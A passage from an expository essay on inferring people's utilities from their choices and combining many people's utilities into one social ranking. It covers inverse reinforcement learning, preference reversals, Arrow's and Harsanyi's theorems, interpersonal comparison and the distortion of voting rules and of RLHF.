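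It is also unclear what causes the noise in Ann's choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices. Economists usually assume that Ann always picks what is best for her at the time, for reasons that observers can't fully see, such as her mood. Computer scientists often assume instead that she gets some reward from varying her choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two assumptions can lead to exactly the same behaviour. Ann may also simply be making mistakes when she orders coffee. The explanation matters because a waiter who always brought her tea would help her if her coffee orders were mistakes, but would make some days worse if she really wanted coffee on those days.

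*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, comparisons with logistic errors can reveal more about utilities than error-free comparisons. But this result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. Suppose someone daydreams through half the questions, answers those at random, and gets the rest right. She picks the better option 75% of the time, however much better it is. Under the logistic model, that rate implies a utility difference of about 1.1, even if the real difference is enormous.

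Beliefs cause a similar problem. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £2 if it stays dry. She may think that the probability of rain is 2/3 and value a pound equally in any weather. Or she may think that the probability is 1/2 and value a pound twice as much when it rains, perhaps because she'll need a taxi. Economists call this state-dependent utility. Her bets reveal only the combined effect of probability and value:

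2/3 × 1 × £1 = 1/3 × 1 × £2

1/2 × 2 × £1 = 1/2 × 1 × £2

Watching her learn doesn't reveal which probability she holds. Suppose she sees a forecast that is three times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. Her probability of a wet day should then rise to 6/7 if it was 2/3, or to 3/4 if it was 1/2. In both cases, she would now need £6 on a dry day to match £1 on a wet one.

An analyst could assume that money is worth the same to a person in all weather and infer her beliefs from her choices, or assume that her beliefs match the weather records and infer what money is worth to her in each kind of weather. The choice between these assumptions can matter in practice. If she pays a high price for flood insurance because she overestimates the risk, the correct figures would help her. If she pays it because money would be worth more to her after a flood, she may be right to buy the insurance.

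### Choices that lead to other choices

There are even more possibilities when a choice affects which choices come later. Suppose someone decides every year whether to spend the next year in the city or the country, and seems to decide by tossing a coin. The obvious explanation is that all her choices have a utility of 0. But suppose she gives each year 90% of the weight of the year before, and her choices have these utilities:

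| Where she is | Her choice | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| City | Stay | 1 |
| City | Leave | 10 |
| Country | Move to the city | −9 |
| Country | Stay | 0 |

Staying in the city is worth 10 to her, the same as leaving, even though leaving looks much better. Staying gives her 1, and she can still leave next year, which is worth 9 to her now. Moving to the city has a utility of −9 and puts her in a position worth 9, so it is worth the same as staying in the country. These utilities fit her coin-tossing just as well as the zeros.

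Kang gives a general recipe for such alternatives. We assign any number Φ to each place or situation s, add it to the reward r of every action a she could take there, and subtract its discounted average value in the situation s′ that follows:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s′)]

Here β is the weight of the next year, and Φ is 10 for the city and 0 for the country in the table. If β is known and the person follows the noisy model, this recipe produces every alternative that fits, according to a theorem that Kang attributes to Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

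The alternatives can predict different choices when circumstances change. Suppose attempts to leave the city now fail half the time, but the utilities in the table still apply. Someone with zero utilities would still try to leave 50% of the time. Someone with the utilities in the table would try to leave about 96% of the time, if her noise scale is 1, because she can now get the 10 for leaving and often still be in the city.

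Economists usually choose between the alternatives by fixing the utility of one action in every situation. A well-known model of when to replace bus engines, for example, fixes the utility of replacing the engine. In our example, assuming that choosing the country always has a utility of 0 would rule out the table. Kang points out that this assumption doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. No behaviour can therefore show that the assumption is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that such a rule picks out a single reward function even for someone who doesn't choose as the model assumes, and that this function needn't be her own.

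### Wanting the opposite

So far, we have assumed that people pursue their aims fairly sensibly. Without this assumption, their behaviour doesn't even show whether they want something or its opposite.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house that only four tens could beat, and Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have four tens. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has taken his confidence as a sign that he does have them.

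Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner, because we can choose a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

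In particular, each of these descriptions fits everything a person does:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour anyway.
- Everything she does has a reward of 1, everything else has a reward of 0, and she always picks the action with the highest reward.
- Everything she does has a reward of −1, everything else has a reward of 0, and she always picks the action with the lowest reward.
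- She wants the exact opposite of what we would normally say she wants, and her planner is anti-rational, so it pursues the opposite of whatever she wants.

A chess grandmaster might therefore be someone who desperately wants to lose and is terrible at it.

It is natural to reject such descriptions because they seem needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work if we measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description:

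1. Any planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour can be used to generate that behaviour. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. Given a program for her behaviour, it takes only a few more lines to produce any of the first three descriptions. These are therefore about as simple as a description can be.
3. Turning a sensible description into its anti-rational opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple.
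4. A sensible description is probably longer than the first three, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.

The last step is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible description would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The other steps also depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible description is very short. But it would be hard to justify such a language without already knowing which description was sensible.

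People work out what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. This makes the theorem less worrying for chess, where nobody seriously thinks that grandmasters want to lose, than for cases where people's assumptions conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of the Allais choices in which people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side.

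### Which assumptions would help

One could assume that people make random errors but are more likely to choose better options. This rules out anti-rational planners, but it treats every consistent habit as a preference. If someone forgets her umbrella every morning, a program based on this assumption will count getting wet as her preference.

A less restrictive approach is to study people's mistakes in tasks where we already know what they want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes research that estimated people's driving skill by assuming they didn't want to hit obstacles. Researchers could then use what they learned about someone's mistakes to infer her aims elsewhere. This only works if she makes similar mistakes in both settings, and researchers probably can't learn much about how a person chooses a career from how she drives.

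We could also look at how Alice reached her decision. If she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called because it was high, she probably wanted the money. But to learn this from her brain, we would first have to know which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob.

Inferred preferences can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a route-planning model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. It improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Many different sets of parameters could produce the same routes, and a driver has no reason to care which one the model uses. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that most of the data sources they studied are enough to find the best behaviour in the situation that produced the data, but may not be enough in a new one.

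If the functions that fit do lead to different recommendations, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest keeping all of them and minimising the worst-case loss, much as the flat-buyer's program did. Suppose we want to know how much better one outcome is than another, and any difference from 0.1 to 0.5 fits the data. The safest estimate is 0.3, which is wrong by at most 0.2. If only 0.1 and 0.5 fit, the safest estimate is still 0.3, even though we know it is wrong. If an error of 0.2 is too large, we need other data or a stronger assumption.

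*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to beliefs. It examines which actions a person or machine might take in new circumstances, given that observers can't tell exactly what that person or machine believes about how the world works.

### Answers that depend on the question

All these methods assume that a person's choices come from a fixed set of preferences, but different ways of asking about the same preference can give different answers.

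The best-known example comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They showed students pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average, such as these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

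The students first chose between the bets in each pair and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students (73%) set a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was much rarer. The bets in that experiment were imaginary, but reversals also occurred in a later one with real payments. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless experiments were to blame, but they found the same pattern in 1979 with stricter controls.

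Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, tested whether these reversals occur because people's preferences run in circles by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Only about a tenth of the reversals fit that explanation. Most occurred because people priced the long shot higher than their own choices implied, probably because pricing a bet draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing between bets draws attention to the chance of winning.

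Health researchers usually get a higher value for a health state from a standard gamble than from a time trade-off. Part of the difference may come from how they calculate the values. Suppose someone is indifferent between ten years with back pain and seven healthy years. The usual time trade-off formula, which counts every year equally, gives back pain a value of 0.7. If the value of a life instead grows with the square root of its length, back pain has a value of √7/√10, or about 0.84. She would then accept up to a 16% risk of death for a cure in a standard gamble, which would also give a value of 0.84.

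The square root is another unknown parameter, and it may not explain the whole difference. *A New Explanation for the Difference Between Time Trade-Off Utilities and Standard Gamble Utilities* (Bleichrodt, 2002) points to several other causes. For example, people may treat small probabilities as larger than they are, or be especially reluctant to risk the years they already have. Correcting for these effects requires a theory of which parts of an answer are mistakes, so the problem of separating the planner from the reward comes up again.

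### Measuring a preference or creating one

These results have two common interpretations. One is that people have stable preferences, but the questions measure them badly. If so, we might find the true values by correcting for known biases, as we would with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The other is that people often construct a preference when somebody asks for it, so their answers depend on the question because they had no preference beforehand.

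The social security experiment gives some evidence for both interpretations. Students with higher digits offered more money for the same wine, and it is hard to believe the digits reflected how much they would enjoy it. But nearly all offered more for the better of two wines, whatever their digits. They seem to have had a stable ranking of the wines but no stable price for either. This would explain why people can be quite consistent within one survey and still give different numbers in the next.

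A third possibility is that the person and the researcher understand the question differently. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) point out in *Constructive Decision Theory* that the researcher usually decides what counts as the same event or outcome. If a patient doesn't realise that "90% survive" and "10% die" describe the same operation, she can respond to them differently and still maximise expected utility as she understands the options. Blume and colleagues therefore build the possible events and outcomes from the person's own choices. This makes her easier to understand, but it doesn't determine how a doctor should describe the operation.

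### Attempts to recover a true preference

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to measure welfare without deciding what people really want. They count one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. Suppose someone in a cafeteria takes whichever of cake and fruit comes first, but always chooses either over a stale roll. Then both count as better for her than the roll, but neither counts as better than the other.

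This rule gives a range of values for a good instead of a single value. If a buyer would pay $10 for a bottle of wine after thinking of a low number and $25 after thinking of a high one, she is better off buying it at $8 and not buying it at $30. The rule gives no answer at $15. If people's choices vary a lot, these ranges could be too wide to be useful. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to narrow them by ignoring choices that were clearly mistakes, such as those of someone who misread a label. But the analyst needs evidence other than the choices to decide what counts as a mistake.

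Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would choose if they had full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, object that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They imagine someone who reasons perfectly but has the same feelings as an ordinary cafeteria customer. If he finds cake more tempting when it is at the front, he can choose it there without making any error of fact or reasoning. We therefore have no grounds to expect that perfect reasoning would lead him to choose the same dessert wherever it was placed.

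This is a strong objection to the idea that removing errors will always reveal a consistent set of preferences. It is weaker against more modest corrections. For example, a customer with a nut allergy who chooses a cake without knowing that it contains nuts is making a mistake by her own standards. Sugden proposes judging policies by whether they give people more opportunities to get what they might want, which neither requires nor supplies a utility function.

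In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong suggested building a utility function instead of trying to discover one. His plan starts with the small comparisons that people make in their minds, for example when someone imagines walking home with and without an umbrella. He would then weight these comparisons, put them on a common scale and combine them. He would also include people's preferences about their preferences, so a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes could reduce the weight of her craving. Armstrong claims only that the result could be an adequate utility function, not that it would be the only correct one. Setting the weights differently could produce a different function, and the person's preferences about her preferences may not be enough to choose between the two.

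Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed a more ambitious idealisation in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), as a goal for a future superintelligent machine. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred has decided on box A but his volition is to get box B. Harsanyi's informed preferences would give the same result. But Yudkowsky also asked what people would want if they could think faster and were more like the people they wished to be. This idealisation changes the people themselves as well as the facts they have.

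The order of these changes could affect the result. The student who couldn't choose between law and the clarinet might become devoted to music if she spent a year with an orchestra first, or to law if she spent it in a courtroom. Either future self could know everything the other knew and still be glad of how she had turned out. Yudkowsky anticipated that different extrapolations might give different results, and wanted the machine to act only where they mostly agreed, so it might have to leave the choice of career to the student.

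## Combining many people's utilities into one function

Flat-buyers and patients can choose for themselves, but a council building one library for a town needs a single ranking that reflects everyone's preferences. The least it can ask of each person is to rank the options, as most elections do.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three councillors rank three projects like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
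|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Library | Park | Pool |
| Ben | Park | Pool | Library |
| Cleo | Pool | Library | Park |

Ana and Cleo prefer the library to the park, Ana and Ben prefer the park to the pool, and Ben and Cleo prefer the pool to the library. Each councillor has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

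The council could use points instead, with two for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. But suppose three of five voters rank the park first, the library second and the pool last, while the other two rank the library first, the pool second and the park last. The library wins by 7 points to 6. If those two voters move the pool to last place, the park gets 8 points and wins, although nobody has changed how they rank the park against the library.

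The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule avoids all such problems. Eastaugh (2024), in *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics*, gives exact versions of his conditions, which are roughly these:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule turns any set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive social ranking.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers x to y, so does society.
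- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences society always adopts, whatever the others want.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule satisfies all four.

In the 1970s, the economists Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann developed a proof that centers on the cycle above. A group is decisive if society prefers one option to another whenever all the group's members do.

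1. By unanimity, the whole society is a decisive group.
2. If two groups are decisive, so are the people who belong to both. Suppose any two councillors were decisive. Ana and Cleo would put the library above the park, and Ana and Ben would put the park above the pool. A transitive ranking must then put the library above the pool, which only Ana wants. By independence, she would get her way on the library and the pool whenever the other two disagreed with her, and a further argument extends this to every pair of options.
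3. For any group, either that group or the rest of society is decisive.
4. So if we split a decisive group into two parts, one of the parts is decisive. If the first isn't, then everyone outside it is, and the overlap between those people and the original group is the second part. In a finite society, we can keep splitting until one person is left, and that person is a dictator.

Majority rule can do without a dictator because its rankings need not be transitive. We can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by restricting the preferences people may have. If the only question is how much to spend on the park, and everyone prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, the majority preferences of an odd number of voters never form a cycle. But most policies differ in more than one respect, so this result doesn't cover them.

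### What rankings leave out

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued from 1970 on that the theorem is so restrictive largely because it excludes information. Arrow's framework leaves out whether Ben slightly prefers the park or badly needs it, and whether he is much worse off than Ana.

Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds if we replace the rankings with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which do carry information about intensity. Independence requires society to rank the park and the library using only people's utilities for those two. If Ben's are 0.9 and 0.1, we can turn them into 0.51 and 0.5 by changing the zero point and unit of his scale, which the theory allows. A rule that doesn't depend on this arbitrary choice must give the same ranking in both cases, so the only information it can use about Ben is that he prefers the park.

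Comparisons between people make more rules available, and different comparisons support different rules. Suppose two plans would give Ana and Ben these utilities:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Plan 2 | 6 | 5 |

If we can compare one person's utility differences with another's, we can say that Ana's loss of 4 from moving to plan 2 is larger than Ben's gain of 3, so the utilitarian sum favours plan 1. We don't need to know who is better off, and adding 100 to both of Ben's numbers would not change which plan has the larger sum.

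If we can compare levels instead, we can tell that Ben is worse off under plan 1 than anyone would be under plan 2. A rule that helps the worst-off person first, similar to one the philosopher John Rawls defended, therefore favours plan 2. Using this rule doesn't require knowing the sizes of the gains and losses. If we took the square root of every number, Ben would still be the worst off, but plan 2 would now have the higher sum.

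Someone who can compare both levels and differences could also give a person's gains more weight the worse off that person is. Choosing among these rules is a moral decision.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955, Harsanyi gave the best-known argument that the answer must be a sum. He assumed that:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. Society's preferences over lotteries satisfy them too.
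3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

It follows that, apart from an arbitrary constant, society's utility function has the form

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x)

for some weights a₁ to aₙ. If society also sides with anyone whose preference nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

By the third premise, two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utility must be equally good for society, so W can depend only on people's utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of what the two lotteries would give them. By the second premise, W must also be the average of its values for the two lotteries. A weighted sum of utilities has this property, but a sum of squares doesn't, since the average of 0² and 2² is 2, while the square of the average of 0 and 2 is 1.

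Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out Harsanyi's approach, because Harsanyi considers one society with fixed preferences, while Arrow requires a rule that works consistently for every possible set of rankings.

But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights. Suppose Ana and Ben have to choose between options A and B:

| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ben's utilities doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
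| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The plain sum is higher for A. If we double Ben's utilities, they describe his preferences just as well, but the sum is then higher for B. In general, the weighted sum is higher for B if Ben's weight is more than 5/3 of Ana's. Both rankings satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises, and so would ignoring Ben completely, unless we require positive weights.

Critics have also disputed the second premise. In an example adapted from the economist Peter Diamond, a hospital has one dose of a drug that Ana and Ben need equally. If it is equally good to give the dose to either of them, independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Ana. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender can count unfairness as part of the outcome, just as we could count disappointment in Allais's lotteries, but this adds another parameter that somebody has to set.

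Sen objected that the sum in Harsanyi's theorem needn't be a sum of well-being. If Ana turns down risky lotteries, her utilities rise more slowly at the top of the scale. This could mean that further improvements add less to her well-being, or that she just dislikes risk. The theorem uses the same numbers for her either way.

### Where the weights could come from

In the 1930s, Robbins denied that science could compare people's utilities. He recalled the story of a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's doctrine because he thought himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathize with the Brahmin, but saw no scientific way to prove him wrong. He thought that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was an ethical assumption.

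The main objection to this view is that it seems to prove too much. Almost anyone would say that breaking a leg is worse for one person than stubbing a toe is for another, and we don't usually regard this as merely an ethical stance. In *Intraspecific economics*, Schulz (2025) compares the issue to the more general problem of knowing other people's minds. The empiricist claim that a difference between two people's utilities is meaningless if no evidence could reveal it relies on a disputed theory of meaning. And although choices don't provide such evidence, something else might.

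Without comparing one person's gains with another's losses, we can recommend only changes that nobody opposes, which rules out nearly every tax and most new roads. Governments that add up benefits therefore give some weight to each person's benefits, even if they don't say so.

Harsanyi thought we could find the weights by imagining ourselves in other people's places. We would ask whether we would rather be in Ana's circumstances with her attitudes or in Ben's circumstances with his. The attitudes matter because a quiet evening that suits Ana could be miserable for Ben. Harsanyi would have preferred to calculate people's satisfaction from the laws of psychology, but thought nobody knew those laws well enough.

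He compared the person making this judgement to a historian with strong political views, who can't get rid of bias but can come reasonably close to objectivity. He accepted that different judges might reach somewhat different conclusions. Even a small difference could change the choice for Ana and Ben, since a judge who gave Ben 1.5 times Ana's weight would choose A, and one who gave him 1.8 times her weight would choose B.

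Harsanyi also wanted Socrates to understand a fool's values sympathetically "yet without losing sight" of their limitations. This makes it hard to see how Socrates could keep his own values out of the comparison. Another judge who thought less of scholarship might give the fool a larger weight, and we couldn't use Harsanyi's method to decide which judge was right.

#### Putting everyone on the same scale

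One rule that needs no judge gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. It has some appeal as a principle of equality, since everyone gets the same range of influence, but it also treats everyone as having the same amount at stake. If two people share a room, and one slightly prefers it cool while the other would fall ill in the cold, the rule gives both preferences the same weight.

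Rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 also makes the weights depend on the list of options. Suppose Ben's utility for option B is 0.6 on a scale where his favourite option, C, is 1. If C is cancelled, B becomes his best option and its utility rises to 1, so A and B tie. We could avoid this by including every possible outcome, but then the comparison of A and B would depend on the worst torture and greatest bliss that each person could experience.

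Edgeworth suggested a different unit in 1881, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, which he assumed is equally large for everyone. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived this assumption in 1975 from the principle that a change is an improvement if at least half of the population prefers it and nobody notices becoming worse off.

Suppose there are four people, and call a change just too small for a person to notice one unit for that person. We make the first two people better off by one unit each and the other two worse off by one unit each. If welfare varies continuously, Ng's principle implies that social welfare stays the same, because the slightest extra gain for the first pair would make the change an improvement, and the slightest extra loss for the second pair would make it a worsening. Next, the first and third people gain one unit each while the second and fourth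 lose one, and social welfare again stays the same. The second and third people are now back where they started, the first has gained two units, and the fourth has lost two. Since social welfare hasn't changed, one person's unit must count as much as another's.

We could then count the noticeable steps between A and B. If there are 20 for Ana and 30 for Ben, B wins. But it isn't obvious that people who notice smaller differences have more at stake. A trained taster may notice ten steps between two wines where a novice notices two, but doesn't necessarily care five times as much about which wine they get.

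Ng's principle is also a moral premise. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off might reject a noticeable gain for the comfortable half of a population if it caused an unnoticeable loss for the other half, especially if this happened every year.

#### Multiplying instead of adding

The psychologist Louis Narens and the philosopher Brian Skyrms try to avoid the exchange rate by multiplying people's utilities. Browning and Veit (2021) explain the proposal in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*, a review of Narens and Skyrms's book. If we rescale Ben's utility so that it doubles under every option, every product doubles too, and the ranking stays the same.

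This requires a meaningful zero point, which ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities lack. Narens and Skyrms find one by considering preferences over experiences of different lengths. An experience has zero intensity if having it for an hour is exactly as good as not having it at all. Suppose that, measured from this point, Ana and Ben have the following utilities:

| | Ana | Ben | Product | Product with Ben's utilities doubled |
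|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 10.4 |

Ana still gains 1 from A, and Ben still gains 0.6 from B, but A now wins whatever unit is used for Ben's utility. The result does, however, depend on the zero points. If Ben's utilities were 0.5 for A and 1.1 for B, the products would be 1.5 for A and 2.2 for B, so B would win.

The rule can combine a group's pleasures, or its pains, but Browning and Veit report that Narens and Skyrms see no obvious way to put the two together. We can't simply subtract the pain from the pleasure, because each total is a product rather than a sum. The rule also can't compare populations of different sizes. Adding a person with a utility of 2 doubles the product, but if we measured that person's utility in larger units and got 0.5, adding them would halve the product.

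Multiplying people's utilities causes another problem when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a coin toss gives Ana a utility of 3 and Ben 1 if it lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. A safe option gives each of them 1.9. If we multiply before averaging, the toss scores 3 and the safe option scores 3.61, so society prefers the safe option. But both Ana and Ben prefer the toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 2. If we average first, the toss scores 4, so society prefers it too. But then society also prefers tossing the coin to either of its possible results, which violates independence.

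Even without these problems, multiplying utilities would not be morally neutral. It ranks two people having a utility of 2 each above one having 3 and the other 1, while adding ranks these outcomes equally.

Narens and Skyrms also suggest that people could agree on an exchange rate and then go back to adding utilities. Comparisons would then, they say, "have a moral status rather than a factual one". Several rates could be stable, and which one people reached would depend on their goodwill towards each other. This seems workable among friends. But a powerful group could impose a rate that favoured itself, and on this view nobody could object that the rate was factually wrong.

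#### Shared biology

Browning and Veit think there probably are facts about how different people's utilities compare, because humans have similar anatomy and a common evolutionary history. Schulz examines this argument by comparing utility with liver function. Natural selection favours livers that work well, and people are closely related, so we can expect most human livers to work in much the same way. Perhaps the same is true of whatever determines how strongly people want things.

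Schulz finds this unconvincing as it stands. Leaves on a sugar maple are recognisably similar, but some are twice as wide as others, and a twofold difference would reverse the choice between A and B. Selection can also produce several successful variants, as it seems to have done with haemoglobin production in Tibetan highlanders. Most importantly, people learn much of what they want from their culture, and may also learn how intensely to want it.

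This last point leads Schulz to argue, more optimistically, that stories and rituals that teach useful skills can also teach people how strongly to react to events. In a simulation, ten families start with random farming methods and random utility scales, both numbered up to 100. The most successful farmers' method and scale become part of a founding myth, and later generations move towards both. The scale has no effect on survival, but it spreads along with the farming method. The society's scales ended up between 70 and 80 in one run and between 25 and 35 in another.

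If those numbers were the sizes of people's units, two people from the same society would differ by a factor of at most about 1.14, too little to change the choice between A and B. Two people from different societies would differ by a factor of 2 to 3.2, which could change the choice. Schulz concludes that comparisons are probably possible in some cases and harder across cultures. The simulation makes this plausible but is weak evidence for it, because it assumes that people learn intensities from myths. Schulz acknowledges that people might learn only how to express intensities.

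### Using a range of weights

None of these methods gives weights precise enough to settle every close decision, but Sen pointed out that we often don't need that precision. His example was Nero playing the fiddle while Rome burned. We can be confident that the Romans lost more than Nero gained without knowing exactly how to compare their utilities.

Sen called this partial comparability. We choose a range of reasonable weights and say that one option is better than another only if its sum is higher for every weight in the range. Suppose Ana's weight is 1, Ben's is somewhere between 1 and 2, and there is a compromise option D:

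| | Ana | Ben | Sum if Ben's weight is 1 | Sum if Ben's weight is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

We can't rank A against B, but D is better than both throughout the range. D beats A whenever Ben's weight is above 0.4 and beats B whenever his weight is below 8, so Ana and Ben could disagree about the exchange rate by a factor of nearly twenty and still agree on D.

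The arithmetic is the same as for the student with two utility functions, but here the functions differ in how they weigh people. If we allow every positive weight, we can rank only pairs of options on which nobody's preferences conflict. As we narrow the range of weights, we can rank more pairs, and with a single set of weights we can rank them all. We still have to set limits on the range, and these can affect the ranking. An upper limit of 1.6 for Ben's weight would make A better than B, while a limit of 1.7 would leave them unranked.

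### How much rankings can lose

Even if we settle the exchange rate, collecting everyone's utilities may take too long. We might then ask people only for rankings and accept some loss of total utility. The computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this loss, called distortion, in 2006. A rule's distortion is the highest possible value of

total utility of the best option / total utility of the option the rule chooses

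over all the utilities that people with the given rankings might have.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Suppose 50 people prefer A to B, and 50 prefer B to A. The rankings are tied, so a rule might choose A. But the people who prefer A might be almost indifferent, with a utility of about ½ for each option, while the others have a utility of 1 for B and 0 for A. A's total is then about 25 and B's about 75, so the rule gets a third of the possible utility. Tossing a coin would give 50 on average, which reduces the worst-case ratio of possible to achieved utility from 3 to 1.5.

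This example assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1. Researchers need some such assumption, because otherwise one person could care a million times as much as everyone else and the rankings wouldn't show it. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) points out that, without such an assumption, picking an option at random is about as good in the worst case as any other rule. Distortion therefore measures the loss under a chosen way of comparing people, and can't be used to judge whether that choice was right.

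With m options, the rule that elects the option that the most people rank first has a distortion of at most m². The winner is the favourite of at least one in m voters, and each of them gives it a utility of at least 1/m. Its average utility is therefore at least 1/m², and no option can have an average above 1. With ten options, the rule guarantees only a hundredth of the best possible total, and no rule that avoids chance can do fundamentally better as the number of options grows. Rules that use chance can reduce the distortion to roughly the square root of m, according to *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026).

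These are worst cases, and real rankings may be more informative. Ebadian and colleagues show how to compute the lottery with the smallest distortion for a particular set of rankings. They prove that, for any lottery, we can find the worst case by considering only people who divide their utility equally among their top few options and give the rest 0. Each person has only m such possibilities, which makes the calculation fast. They also find that, with only a few options, the exact losses of several rules are much smaller than the general bounds suggest.

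Assuming more about people's preferences can also give better guarantees. If voters and candidates have positions on a map, and each voter's loss is the distance to the winner, some rules never cause more than three times the lowest possible total loss. Anshelevich and colleagues note that these rules can be applied without knowing where anyone is on the map.

#### Noisy comparisons

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study what happens when people disagree about which answers are better. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, β is 1 divided by the noise scale, so a higher β means fewer errors.

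Suppose β is 5, sixty per cent of people prefer x by 0.5, and forty per cent prefer y by 1. Someone in the first group chooses x about 92% of the time, and someone in the second chooses y about 99% of the time. Doubling the strength of a preference changes these percentages only a little, so people choose x in about 56% of all comparisons. But y has the higher average utility, because 0.4 × 1 is more than 0.6 × 0.5.

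Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited data. This is about 1.08 if β is 1, and 2.5 if β is 5. Errors help here, as they can with one person's choices. Unlike the bounds for rankings without errors, this one doesn't grow with the number of options.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a lottery over answers that no other lottery would beat in more than half of comparisons. The more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a single utility function to everybody's choices, as if one person had made them all. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about twice as high, and it can be far higher when the new model has to stay close to the original one, as is usual in practice. These worst-case results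 don't show that existing models lose this much.

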